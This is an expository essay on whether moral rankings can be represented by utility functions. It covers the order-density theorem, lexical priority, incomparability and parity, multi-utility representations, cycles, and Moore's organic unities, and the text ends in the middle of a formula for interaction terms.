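# Non-additive moral value and values that no utility function can represent

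## What does it take for a utility function to represent a moral view?

On one familiar view of morality, every good thing has an amount of value, and the better world is the one with the larger total. Some critics hold that value is non-additive, meaning that the value of a whole can differ from the sum of the values of its parts. Others hold that no utility function can represent certain moral rankings. A utility function assigns real numbers to whole outcomes so that better outcomes get higher numbers and equally good outcomes get equal numbers. These two claims are separate, but arguments that ethics cannot be a utility function often infer the second from the first. Whether that inference is ever sound depends on what a utility function is, and the definition requires less than the name suggests.

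### Rankings

A ranking is a relation that holds between two items when the first is at least as good as the second. One item is better than another when it is at least as good and the reverse does not hold; two items are equally good when each is at least as good as the other. Osborne and Rubinstein (2023), in *Models in Microeconomic Theory*, compare a person's preferences to the answers on a questionnaire that has one question for every pair of alternatives. The answers give the order of the alternatives but not how strongly the person prefers one to another. Economists developed this framework for preferences, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) observes that "better" seems to have the same logic whether it expresses somebody's wishes or an objective fact about value. A moral theorist can therefore use the same questionnaire to record which alternatives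 are morally better.

The items in a moral ranking are whole outcomes, described in enough detail to include everything that matters. The economics chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example that nobody can rank coffee against beer in the abstract, but most people can rank coffee with cereal at seven in the morning against beer with cereal at the same hour. Likewise, a moral theorist considering a broken promise has to rank the full course of events, including why the person broke the promise and what came of it.

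Two conditions on rankings matter throughout. The first is completeness, which requires that for any two items, at least one is at least as good as the other. Someone who cannot say whether the loss of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda may have an incomplete ranking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that such gaps sometimes reflect only a lack of knowledge or reflection, and that the person's ranking is in fact complete. This caveat is important for moral views, because not knowing which of two outcomes is better does not show that neither is better.

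A ranking is transitive when, if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Suppose a thousand cups of coffee are lined up, each with one more grain of sugar than the one before. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain may rank every cup as exactly as good as its neighbour and still prefer the unsweetened first cup to the last, so her ranking is not transitive. The best-known argument that it should be is the money pump. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A, and who will pay ten cents for each swap she prefers, can end up after three swaps with the stamp she started with, thirty cents poorer. Not everyone is convinced by this argument, and according to Hedden and Nebel (2024), in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, some ethicists think that the many dimensions of value make "at least as good as" intransitive,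 incomplete, or both.

### Numbering whole outcomes

A utility function for a ranking assigns a real number to each outcome, such that one outcome gets at least as high a number as another exactly when it is at least as good. A ranking is representable if it has at least one such function. *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* illustrates this for a finite set of alternatives. We write them on lined paper, with better ones on higher rows and equally good ones on the same row, and then number the rows in any way that gives higher rows higher numbers. Any such numbering is a utility function. The numbers record only the order of the alternatives. They don't explain why an alternative is on its row or measure a substance called utility that it contains.

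How many rankings can one number in this way? All the complete and transitive ones, provided that the outcomes are finite or countable. A set is countable if its members fit on a list x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, with each member at some finite place. The list need not follow the order of goodness. Give the nth place the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so that the weights run 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and never total more than 1. Then define:

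u(x) = the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all n for which xₙ is worse than x.

The number u(x) is the total weight of the outcomes worse than x. To see that u is a utility function, suppose first that x is at least as good as y. By transitivity, anything worse than y is also worse than x, so the sum for x includes every term in the sum for y, and u(x) is at least u(y). If x is better than y, the sum for x also includes the weight of y, which the sum for y leaves out because y is not worse than itself. So u(x) is greater than u(y). By completeness, if x is not at least as good as y, then y is better than x, and u(y) is greater than u(x).

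A small example shows the construction at work. Suppose that one person has wronged another, and that a moralist cares about two things: whether the wrongdoer apologises and whether the victim forgives. Forgiveness after an apology is, in her view, the best outcome. Forgiveness without one condones the wrong, and she ranks it last. The other two outcomes, an apology that the victim rejects and neither apology nor forgiveness, she ranks as equally good and in between. List the four in any order:

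| Place n | Outcome | Places of the worse outcomes | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Apology, no forgiveness | 2 | 1/4 |
| 2 | Forgiveness, no apology | none | 0 |
| 3 | Apology and forgiveness | 1, 2, 4 | 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 13/16 |
| 4 | Neither | 2 | 1/4 |

The numbers match her ranking, including the tie. If she reverses the list, she gets 11/16 for the best outcome, 1/8 for each of the middle two and 0 for the worst, which represents her ranking equally well. The calculation used whole outcomes and their order. It didn't require a value for an apology or for forgiveness, and nothing about the parts of an outcome follows from it.

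Fishburn (1970), in *Utility Theory for Decision Making*, proves the theorem differently, by assigning numbers to the levels of goodness one at a time. A level above all the earlier ones gets a number larger than theirs, a level below them all gets a smaller number, and a level between two earlier ones gets a fraction between their numbers. His version is slightly more general because it allows uncountably many outcomes, as long as there are only countably many levels. The ranking must still be complete and transitive, because it has to match the order of the real numbers. Of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other, and "at least as large as" is transitive.

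In the lecture notes *Utility Maximization 2*, Dean numbers the items one by one in much the same way, then asks his students why the proof fails for uncountable sets. It fails because the items in an uncountable set can't all be put in a list. A complete and transitive ranking with uncountably many levels has a utility function only if it also has a countable order-dense subset. This is a countable set of items that includes, for every better and worse pair, a member ranked between them or level with one of them. Some moral rankings have no such subset.

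### What the numbers can mean

In the table, the best outcome's number is three and a quarter times that of a rejected apology, but in the reversed list it is five and a half times. We therefore can't conclude from the table that the best outcome is three and a quarter times as good. What we can infer from a set of numbers depends on the kind of scale they form, and Hedden and Nebel classify scales by which changes to the numbers preserve all the real information.

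| Scale | Permitted changes | Familiar case | Claims about value that need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Any that keep the order | Mohs hardness of minerals | x is better than y |
| Interval | Multiply by a positive number, add any number | Celsius temperature | x exceeds y by twice as much as y exceeds z |
| Ratio | Multiply by a positive number | Length in metres | x is twice as good as y; the value of x is the sum of the values of y and z |

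The theorem for countable sets gives only an ordinal scale. Some moral theories may not provide anything more than that. Hedden and Nebel mention certain deontological theories, which judge acts by duties and prohibitions and seem only to rank options.

Nebel (2023), in *The Sum of Well-Being*, explains why adding values requires a ratio scale. On the Mohs scale, the number for diamond equals the number for topaz plus the number for gypsum, but diamond's hardness is not the sum of the other two hardnesses. On an interval scale, such as temperature in Celsius, only differences can be added meaningfully. If two bodies are each at 2°C, adding the readings gives 4°C, but adding the same temperatures in Fahrenheit gives 71.2°F, which is nearly 22°C. The first sum adds two distances from the freezing point of water, and a different starting point gives a different answer. Choosing some level and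 calling it zero doesn't solve the problem, because one must then show that things at that level have none of the quantity. Lengths can be added because addition represents a physical operation, laying rods end to end. Nebel looks for an equivalent operation for well-being and finds that every candidate he considers carries controversial commitments about what is good. He leaves open whether there is such a thing as the sum of well-being.

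### Additive and separable

Value is additive when the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* introduces the idea with someone choosing between two flats. One is small, central and £800 a month; the other is larger, suburban and £600. She scores the first +2 for location, −1 for size and −3 for rent, a total of −2. The second gets −2, +3 and −1, a total of 0, so it wins. This result depends on how she divides the considerations. If she also listed "short commute" and "can get up later" separately, each worth +1 for the central flat and −1 for the other, the totals would be 0 and −2, and the central flat would win because she had counted location three times.

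Separability is the key condition for a ranking of whole flats to come from a sum like this. A ranking is separable when the order of the options for one part does not depend on what the other parts are like. Rent looks separable, because the cheaper of two flats alike in size and location is better, whatever that size and location are. A ranking is weakly separable if it passes this test for each attribute on its own. Strong separability extends the test to combinations of attributes, and it is easier to violate. A flat-hunter might prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach when both cost £500, but have the opposite preference when both cost £400. Her ranking of size and location together then depends on the rent.

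Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that strong separability is what a sum requires. As *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* states the result, leaving technical conditions aside, a complete and transitive ranking over at least three attributes that matter has a utility function that is a sum over those attributes if and only if it is strongly separable. (With only two attributes, a stronger condition has to take its place.)

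Even if one utility function for a ranking is not a sum, another may be. In one of the textbook's exercises, a person cares only about wealth and height, and her utility is her wealth multiplied by her height. The logarithm of that product is the logarithm of wealth plus the logarithm of height. Taking logarithms of positive numbers keeps their order, so the sum represents her ranking equally well. By contrast, the moralist's ranking of apologies is not even weakly separable, and no renumbering can turn it into a sum. Forgiveness makes the outcome better if there was an apology and worse if there was not, so any utility function for her ranking must go up with forgiveness in the first case and down in the second. A sum would add the same number for forgiveness in both cases.

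The other caution is that a sum can represent a ranking without showing that the value in question is additive. If a fixed list of attributes determines the ranking of flats, adding a constant to every flat's score for size does not change their order. The sum therefore ranks flats correctly even if size has no natural zero, and so no ratio scale. Similarly, Nebel argues that for a fixed population, a sum of interval-scale numbers can order alternatives by people's total gains and losses without being a sum of their well-being.

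### Three questions in one

Some of the trouble comes from the word "utility", which in plain English means usefulness. Broome (1999), in *‘Utility’*, traces how Jeremy Bentham narrowed it to a tendency to produce benefit or happiness, and how economists after W. S. Jevons came to use it for the good produced. Economists then defined it technically as the value of a function that represents a person's preferences. In *Lessons from economics*, Broome complains that economists still use the word both for a person's good and for a representation of her preferences, and that philosophers now do the same. He would not use "utility" for a person's good at all, since we already have the words "good" and "wellbeing".

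The complaint matters here because a utility function in the technical sense is not inherently connected with utilitarianism, the view that the value of a state of affairs is the sum of people's well-being. The moralist in the example has a view that a utility function can represent, even though she ranks outcomes by apology and forgiveness and never adds up anyone's well-being.

Even in the technical sense, "can it be a utility function?" has three readings. It can mean whether any numbering of whole outcomes follows the moral order, whether some such numbering is a sum over the parts of each outcome, or whether a numbering ranks risky acts by expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Fishburn treats these topics in separate chapters with separate conditions, and the answers can differ. The ranking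 of apologies can be numbered, but not by a sum. As for risk, the moralist's ranking of outcomes alone does not determine which numbering she should use. She could number her best, middle and worst outcomes 10, 9 and 0, or 10, 1 and 0. An act with an even chance of the best and the worst has an expected utility of 5 on both numberings, so it ranks below the middle outcome on the first and above it on the second.

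In these terms, moral value is non-additive if the value of a whole is not the sum of the values of its parts. No utility function can represent a moral ranking if no assignment of numbers, additive or not, matches the ranking's order.

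## Which moral rankings have no utility function at all?

A ranking has a utility function if and only if it is complete and transitive and has a countable order-dense subset. Mandler (2020), in *The lexicographic method in preference theory*, calls this the most important result in utility theory. He credits it to Garrett Birkhoff (1948) and Gérard Debreu (1954) and traces its origins to Georg Cantor's work of 1895. A moral ranking can therefore fail to have a utility function in three ways: it can lack a countable order-dense subset, leave some pairs of outcomes unranked, or violate transitivity. Philosophers have defended moral views of each kind.

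### The order-density theorem

The density condition is easiest to understand by using it to build a utility function. Suppose that a ranking is complete and transitive and has a countable order-dense subset with members d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on. Mandler compares each outcome with each member, scoring the outcome 2 if it is better, 1 if the two are equally good, and 0 if it is worse. The outcome's utility is the sum of these scores, with the nth score multiplied by 2⁻ⁿ, much as in the construction for countable sets. Now let x be better than y. By transitivity, y cannot score higher than x against any member. At least one member lies between x and y or is exactly as good as one of them, and x scores higher than y against that member, so x has the larger total.

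The condition is also necessary. Aleskerov, Bouyssou and Monjardet (2006) prove this in *Numerical representations of binary relations with thresholds*, using the rational numbers (fractions of whole numbers). The rationals are countable, and there is one between any two different real numbers. Given a utility function u, the proof chooses, for each pair of rationals, one outcome whose utility lies between them, if there is one. If some outcome z ranks strictly between x and y, one rational lies between u(x) and u(z) and another between u(z) and u(y), so the outcome chosen for that pair also ranks between x and y. The remaining pairs have no outcome between them, and Aleskerov and colleagues call these jumps. Each jump leaves a gap in the utilities. The gaps don't overlap and each contains a rational, so there are only countably many. Adding one outcome from the top of each gap completes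 the order-dense subset.

The definition needs the phrase "or level with one of them". Whole numbers serve as their own utility function, but no whole number lies between 3 and 4, so a definition that required a member strictly between every pair would wrongly exclude them.

### Priority over a continuous quantity

Debreu's own example of a ranking that violates the density condition uses lexical priority, a rule on which any gain in one value outranks every gain in another, and the second value only breaks ties. Suppose a moralist prefers whichever outcome contains less suffering, however slight the difference, and considers pleasure only when the suffering is exactly equal. Let (r, s) stand for an outcome, where r is the degree of relief from suffering and s is the amount of pleasure, and let both vary continuously. Her ranking is complete and transitive. To show that it has no utility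 function, suppose that it had one, u.

1. Take two levels of pleasure, 0 and 1. For every r, the outcome (r, 1) is better than (r, 0), so u(r, 1) is greater than u(r, 0). Each level of relief therefore has its own interval on the number line, running from u(r, 0) up to u(r, 1).
2. Take any higher level of relief, r′. Since relief has priority, (r′, 0) is better than (r, 1), and u(r′, 0) is greater than u(r, 1). The whole interval for r′ lies above the whole interval for r.
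3. Each interval contains a rational number. Pick one from each. Because the intervals don't overlap, no two levels of relief get the same rational.
4. The rationals fit on a list, but Cantor proved that the real numbers do not. There are too few rationals to give each level of relief its own, so u cannot exist.

The proof uses only two levels of pleasure, and Aleskerov and colleagues present Debreu's example with a second value that can only be 0 or 1. A moral ranking with a yes-or-no tie-breaker can therefore lack a utility function. For example, someone who minimises suffering, and who prefers a kept promise to a broken one when suffering is exactly equal, has a ranking with no utility function. Nothing ranks between the kept and the broken promise at a given level of suffering, so an order-dense subset must include a member of every such pair. There are uncountably many pairs, so no order-dense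 subset is countable.

A ranking has no utility function if representing it would require uncountably many separate gaps in the real numbers. Textbooks often blame the difficulty of fitting many dimensions into one, but Mandler shows that this is a mistake. He constructs rankings of bundles of several continuous goods that have utility functions even though no two bundles are equally good, so the real numbers can accommodate that many distinctions.

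A theory may also have no utility function even if it contains no explicit rule of priority. In *Aggregating Infinite Utility Streams with InterGenerational Equity*, Basu and Mitra (2003) consider an endless series of generations, each with its own level of well-being. They impose two conditions, which are explained in *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*. Strong Pareto requires that making one generation better off and none worse off is an improvement. Intergenerational equity requires that rearranging the levels of well-being among generations makes no difference to the value of the whole, though the result needs this only for rearrangements of finitely many levels. Basu and Mitra prove that no real-valued function satisfies both conditions.

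The proof uses the same method as Debreu's. Label the generations with the rationals between 0 and 1, using each rational once. For every real number r between 0 and 1, consider a history in which the generations labelled below r have well-being 1 and all the others have 0. Raising one of the others from 0 to 1 is an improvement, so the utilities of the original and improved histories are the endpoints of an interval. Now take a larger number r′. Infinitely many generations have labels between r and r′, and by equity, raising one of these instead would be equally good. The original history for r′ has everyone at least as well off as that would, and some generations better off, so it is better than the improved history for r. The intervals therefore don't overlap, and each contains a rational that no other interval contains. This is impossible, because there is an interval for every r and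 there are more real numbers between 0 and 1 than rationals. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) extends the result to the overtaking criterion, which ranks one history above another if its running total of well-being eventually moves ahead and stays there.

*The non-existence of a utility function and the structure of non-representable preference* (2002) sorts all the complete and transitive rankings without a utility function into four classes. The planar chains include the lexical ranking of suffering and pleasure, and the long chains include rankings that go up or down through an uncountable succession of steps. The other two classes, Aronszajn-like and Souslin chains, come from advanced set theory and have no obvious use in ethics.

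### An absolute ban on lying that has a utility function

It is tempting to conclude that no view with absolute priorities has a utility function. This is false, because step 4 of the proof needs the first value to have uncountably many levels. Suppose that a second moralist ranks outcomes first by the number of lies told, L, and then by welfare, W. No gain in welfare, however large, compensates for a single extra lie. Lies come in whole numbers, and the following function represents her ranking:

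u = −L + arctan(W)/π

The arctangent increases with W but stays between −π/2 and π/2. The welfare term therefore stays strictly between −1/2 and 1/2, so any two outcomes differ by less than 1 in that term, while one extra lie subtracts 1.

| Lies L | Welfare W | arctan(W)/π | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1,000 | −0.49968 | −0.49968 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.4999997 | −0.5000003 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.75 |
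| 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 0.4999997 | −1.5000003 |

The honest outcome with terrible welfare gets a higher number than the outcome with one lie and enormous welfare. The margin is small, but it is positive at every finite level of welfare. Among outcomes with one lie, more welfare gives a higher number, as it should.

The function adapts one from Zheng, in *A Note on Utility Representations of Lexicographic Preferences*. Zheng also proves that a lexical ranking of several values, each with infinitely many possible levels, has a utility function exactly when every value except the last has only countably many levels. The levels needn't be evenly spaced like whole numbers. For example, if the first value can be any rational number, one can list the rationals and reserve a gap of 2⁻ⁿ on the utility scale for the nth, which leaves room for the second value at every level.

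Whether an absolute prohibition has a utility function can therefore depend on a detail that moral philosophers rarely specify. A prohibition on lying has one if violations are simply counted, but not if lies also vary continuously in gravity and the slightest difference in gravity outranks all welfare. Leximin, the rule that gives priority to the worst-off person and then to the next worst-off, also has no utility function when well-being is continuous.

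The function for lies and welfare is also a sum, with one term for each attribute, so even an additive representation can include an absolute ban on lying. But the welfare term is a poor measure of welfare. Going from 0 to 1 adds 0.25 to it, while going from 1,000 to 1,000,000 adds about 0.0003. This doesn't matter if the numbers are used only to record an order, but it would if they were also used to rank risky acts.

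### Ordered lists and infinitesimals

When lexical priority does rule out a utility function, the simplest replacement is an ordered list of numbers. The moralist who cares first about suffering can give each outcome the pair (r, s) and rank the pairs by the first entry in which they differ, as a dictionary orders words. According to Mandler, John Chipman showed in 1960 that every complete and transitive ranking can be represented this way if the list can be long enough. Varma (1989), in *Where Utility Functions Do Not Exist*, points out that for some rankings even a countably infinite list is too short.

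An ordered list preserves every comparison and shows which value has priority, but it doesn't provide a single quantity for how good an outcome is overall. It also provides no rate of exchange between the entries, although someone who believes in lexical priority will not regard that as a loss.

A different approach keeps a single number for each outcome but extends the number system. An infinitesimal is a positive number smaller than 1/n for every whole number n. No real number fits this description, but there are larger systems, including the hyperreal numbers, that contain infinitesimals and follow the ordinary rules of arithmetic. Rizza (2015), in *Nonstandard utilities for lexicographically decomposable orderings*, represents the lexical ranking of two continuous quantities by

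u(r, s) = r + εs

where ε is an infinitesimal. Compare (3, 1,000,000) with (3.001, 0). The first gets 3 + 1,000,000ε and the second gets 3.001. A million times ε is still smaller than 0.001, so the slightly greater relief wins. If r is the same in both outcomes, it cancels and s decides. Rizza cites a theorem of Heinz Skala that every complete and transitive ranking has a utility function of this extended kind.

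Infinitesimal utilities let us add and subtract across the two values, unlike ordered lists with a separate entry for each value. But the ranking doesn't determine which infinitesimal to use. Replacing ε with ε² gives the same order, although it makes the utility of every unit of pleasure infinitely smaller. The numbers also lack a property of the reals, that enough copies of any positive amount exceed any other amount. They could not represent the priority if they had it.

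### Incomplete rankings

Doubts about completeness are as old as modern utility theory. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern questioned the assumption themselves, and Robert Aumann called it "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint" (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas 2021, *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*). In a standard moral example from Jean-Paul Sartre, a student in occupied France had to choose between caring for his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces in Britain.

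Chang (1997), in *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, stresses that things can be comparable without a common unit. The ranking of lies and welfare, for example, has no rate of exchange between the two but still compares every pair of outcomes. So the lack of a common unit for filial duty and patriotism doesn't show that the student's options are not comparable. Showing that requires an argument that neither option is better and that they are not equally good.

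The usual argument relies on a small improvement. Suppose neither staying nor leaving is better, and the journey to Britain then becomes slightly safer. Leaving by the safer route is better than leaving by the original one, but it still doesn't seem better than staying. If staying and leaving had been equally good, anything better than leaving would also have been better than staying, so they were not equally good.

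Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, credits this argument to Ronald de Sousa and applies it to a choice between careers in law and philosophy, where an extra $1,000 for the lawyer doesn't make law the better career. She then considers the objection that one career may be better without our knowing it. She first replies with a case in which someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of tea and finds that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. Ignorance is an implausible explanation here, because the taster can hardly be mistaken about which drink tastes better to her.

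People have no such authority about morality, so Chang adds the case of a hiring committee. Its members study two philosophers' work thoroughly and conclude that neither shows more talent. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion and haven't just failed to find a winner. That makes ignorance a less attractive explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people can miss a small difference even when they judge carefully, whether about talent or about morality.

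Chang also has a version of the argument that doesn't depend on judging a particular pair. Suppose that adding one dollar to a lawyer's salary can never change a legal career from worse than a philosophical one to better. Law is better at a high enough salary and worse at a low enough one, so at some salary in between it must be neither. The two careers can't be equally good at that salary, because fifty cents more would then make law better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a one-dollar raise could take law from worse to better after all.

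Most philosophers who accept such arguments conclude that the options are incomparable. Chang thinks instead that they can be "on a par", a fourth way of being comparable besides better, worse and equally good. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, but they aren't equally creative either. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with the hopeless Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the last in one respect. Mozart is clearly comparable with Talentlessi. If such a small difference can't make comparable items incomparable, then Mozart is comparable with every sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo. Andersson and Herlitz (2022), in the introduction to *Value Incommensurability*, report that several philosophers have questioned the argument.

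Both of these arguments resemble the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. Chang denies that her cases are merely borderline cases of "better", "worse" or "equally good". John Broome thinks that vagueness explains all of them. In his chapter of *Value Incommensurability*, he imagines a range of journeys to Britain, from nearly hopeless to easy. The worst are definitely worse than staying, the best are definitely better, and for some in the middle it is vague whether they are better. Broome argues that there are no journeys for which leaving is definitely not better, definitely not worse and definitely not equally good.

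Broome's original argument used the collapsing principle. Under this principle, if x is definitely not better than y, but it is not definite that y is not better than x, then y is definitely better than x. This would eliminate the zone of definite incomparability, but Broome now accepts a counterexample by Luke Elson. Elson prefers to spend his holidays in large countries but doesn't otherwise care about their size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but it is vague whether France is better than Ireland. The principle therefore implies that France is definitely better, which requires it to be definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large.

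Broome's remaining case rests largely on a puzzle about successive choices. On Monday the student can stay or leave by a fairly safe route, and he stays. On Tuesday only a dangerous route is open, and he takes it rather than stay. This is worse than leaving on Monday would have been. If staying were definitely incomparable with both journeys, each choice would be permissible, and it would be hard to say where he went wrong. On Broome's account, "better" has many admissible sharpenings, or ways of making it precise. On every sharpening, either the safe journey was better than staying or staying was better than the dangerous journey. So the student definitely made a mistake, even if it isn't definite on which day. This is an elegant explanation if he did make a mistake, but some philosophers will deny that, as Broome himself once did.

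If some options are definitely incomparable or on a par, the ranking is incomplete and has no utility function. If Broome is right, each sharpening is a complete ranking, which has a utility function if it also meets the other conditions. There would then be many candidate utility functions, and it would be vague which is correct.

### Sets of functions that must agree

The case of Sartre's student shows why a single numbering cannot represent an incomplete ranking. If we give staying and leaving the same number because neither is better, the safer journey must get a higher number than staying, since it needs a higher number than the original journey. But it isn't better than staying. If we give staying and leaving different numbers, we rank one above the other. Two numbers are either equal or different, so we cannot use them to mark a pair as not comparable.

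A set of functions can represent some rankings that no single function can. McCarthy and colleagues define a multi-representation as a set of functions such that x is at least as good as y exactly when every function in the set gives x at least as high a number as y. Two functions are enough for Sartre's student, one giving more weight to his mother's needs and the other to the liberation of France.

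| Outcome | First function | Second function |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 8 | 3 |
| Leave by the original route | 4 | 6 |
| Leave by the safer route | 5 | 7 |

Both functions rank the safer route above the original one, so the safer route is better. The two functions give different rankings of staying and leaving, whichever route he takes, so staying is not comparable with leaving by either route. By contrast, each function assigns the same number to equally good outcomes.

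*Partial representations of orderings* (2024), citing Özgür Evren and Efe Ok, notes that this method works for every transitive ranking in which each outcome is at least as good as itself. The proof defines, for each outcome z, a function that assigns 1 to every outcome at least as good as z and 0 to the rest. If x is at least as good as y, then by transitivity every function that assigns 1 to y also assigns 1 to x. If x is not at least as good as y, the function for y assigns 1 to y and 0 to x. In *On the multi-utility representation of preference relations*, Evren and Ok (2011) describe the requirements for such representations as surprisingly weak, except when the set of functions has to be finite.

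Even the lexical ranking of suffering and pleasure has a set of utility functions of this kind, but the set must be uncountable. If it were countable, we could compress each function into a fixed range and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum would be a single utility function for the ranking, which this ranking does not have.

A set of functions preserves the difference between "equally good" and "not comparable", but it doesn't distinguish Chang's parity from incomparability, because the functions rank the options differently in both cases. It also doesn't guarantee an option that is at least as good as all the others, and the student has none. Andersson and Herlitz describe a weaker standard, proposed by Amartya Sen, which permits any option unless an available alternative is better. This standard allows the student to stay or to take the safer route if both are available,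 but it also allows each of his choices on Monday and Tuesday, which together leave him worse off than necessary. McCarthy and colleagues show that some rankings satisfy the usual conditions but have no such set if the functions must also respect probabilities.

### Cycles

Suppose A is better than B, B is better than C, and C is better than A. A utility function u would have to satisfy u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), so u(A) would have to be greater than itself.

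None of the replacements described so far can represent a true cycle, because they all produce transitive rankings. "Greater than" is transitive for infinitesimals too. Mandler proves that comparing ordered lists by the first entry that differs always produces a complete and transitive ranking. A set of functions also produces a transitive ranking, because if every function puts A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, every function puts A at least as high as C. Anyone who accepts a true cycle, perhaps because of a spectrum argument that connects very different outcomes by small steps, has to give up all of these representations.

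Rankings that violate transitivity more mildly can still be represented with numbers, though not by a utility function. For the coffee drinker who can't taste a single grain of sugar, we can number each cup by its grains of sugar, with a minus sign, and count one cup as better only if its number is higher by more than some threshold, say 100. Aleskerov and colleagues survey representations of this type, which keep one number per item but allow items with different numbers to count as equally good. A threshold doesn't help with the cycle from A to B to C, because each number would have to exceed the next by more than the threshold, which is harder than just exceeding it.

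One can still represent a cycle by assigning each pair of outcomes 1 if the first is better, −1 if it is worse and 0 if they are equally good. This preserves every comparison, but no number represents the value of A itself. There is also no best choice among the three outcomes, because each is worse than one of the others.

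## What is an organic unity, and can it be given a number?

Non-additive value is a separate matter from lexical priority, gaps and cycles, each of which can leave a moral ranking without a utility function. Its classic source is G. E. Moore's *Principia Ethica* (1903). In its first chapter, *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, Moore warns against assuming that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. He calls a whole "organic" when its value is "different in amount" from that sum, and later philosophers call such a whole an organic unity.

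The definition presupposes that wholes and parts have amounts of value, and Moore's version of the principle allows the value of a whole to be computed. Idealist philosophers such as F. H. Bradley also denied that the values of parts add up. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005), they thought that the parts' values dissolve in the whole, so nobody can compute its value from theirs.

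### Moore's cases

Moore's first example is the consciousness of a beautiful object, which he thinks has great value. The object has little or no value if nobody is aware of it. If the value of the whole were the sum of the values of its parts, consciousness would have to account for nearly all of it. But being conscious of an indifferent thing has little or no value, so consciousness can't be worth that much.

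Moore's argument works only if "immensely greater" describes a real quantity and not just a higher place in a ranking. Suppose that an empty world is worth 0, an unseen beautiful object 1, consciousness of something indifferent 2, and consciousness of the beautiful object 100. The parts add up to only 3. But if we know only the order of these four outcomes, we can replace 100 with 3, and the whole then equals the sum of its parts. This would not be possible if the unseen object and the bare consciousness were each worth exactly nothing, because the parts would add up to 0 while the whole would still be better than nothing.

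Pleasure in another person's pain makes a stronger case. In *The Ideal*, the last chapter of *Principia Ethica*, Moore counts cruelty among the great evils because it is the enjoyment of something evil. The following numbers are invented, but they are in the order his view requires.

| Outcome | Value |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| A pleasure | +5 |
| Someone's pain | −10 |
| Pleasure taken in that pain | −20 |

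The whole is worth −20, but the pleasure and the pain add up to −5, so a simple sum would count the sadist's enjoyment as an improvement on the pain alone. The interaction term, the amount by which the value of the combination differs from the sum of its parts' separate values, is −20 − 5 + 10 = −15. No renumbering can remove it, because the pleasure, like forgiveness in the ranking of apologies, makes the outcome better in one case (without the pain) and worse in the other (with it), and in a sum each part must always change the total in the same direction.

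Moore considers the objection that when we condemn cruelty, we are really condemning the victim's pain. He replies that even if the pain stays the same, more delight in it makes things worse, so the interaction term can't be a fixed penalty. If the pain is worth −10 by itself, twice the pleasure is worth +10, and the whole drops to −30, the interaction term must be −30 − 10 + 10 = −30. The term has to fall by more than the value of the pleasure rises, however great the pleasure becomes.

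The interaction between a crime and its punishment is positive. Suppose a wicked state of mind is worth −10, the pain of punishment −8, and the two together −6. The parts add up to −18, so the interaction term is +12. In a later part of *The Ideal*, Moore calls the +12 the value of the whole "as a whole" and the −6 its value "on the whole". Since −6 is better than −10, a world that already contains the wickedness is better with the pain added, even if the punishment deters nobody. But Moore sees no reason to think such a combination is ever positively good. He takes the same view of compassion for real suffering. The compassion is good, but the suffering outweighs it, and nobody should want suffering to exist so that someone can pity it.

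Readers who reject retribution will not accept these numbers, but Sven Danielsson's variant of the case relies on a weaker assumption. In one world, Alf commits a crime and suffers for it. In another, Beth commits an equally bad crime and Alf suffers the same punishment. The first world seems better, or at least less bad, because punishing an innocent person is worse than punishing a guilty one. But adding the value of the crime to the value of the suffering would make the two worlds equal, since the crimes are equally bad and Alf's suffering is the same.

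Roderick Chisholm's example contains nothing bad, only two exactly similar paintings and a piece of music, all of them beautiful. Contemplating either painting is slightly better than contemplating the music. Yet contemplating one painting and the music seems better than contemplating both paintings, because it offers more variety. The encyclopedia entry *Organic Unities* mentions a similar claim, that a life whose days get steadily better is better than a life with equally good days in declining order. It also reports the reply that variety and progress are good only for their effects. Lack of variety, for instance, causes boredom, which is bad. Chisholm could stipulate that nobody in his example gets bored, but it is hard to be sure that our intuitions reflect this. Danielsson's case is less open to this reply, since few people object to punishing the innocent only because of its effects.

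### Contributions and interaction terms

A utility function can represent each of these cases, because each contains only a few whole outcomes in a complete and transitive ranking. We can also write any assignment of numbers to finite combinations as a sum of individual contributions and interaction terms, however the parts affect one another.

Let v(S) be the number for the outcome that contains exactly the ingredients in the set S, and let v(∅) be the number for the outcome with none of them. Work upwards from the smallest combinations:

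- The contribution of a single ingredient a is I(a) = v(a) − v(∅).
- The interaction term for a pair is I(a, b) = v(a, b) − v(∅) − I(a) − I(b).
- For any larger combination S, I(S) is v(S) minus v(∅) and minus all the terms for smaller combinations within S.

Rearranging the last line gives the general formula:

v(S) = v(∅) + the sum of I(T) over every non-empty combination T within S, including S itself.

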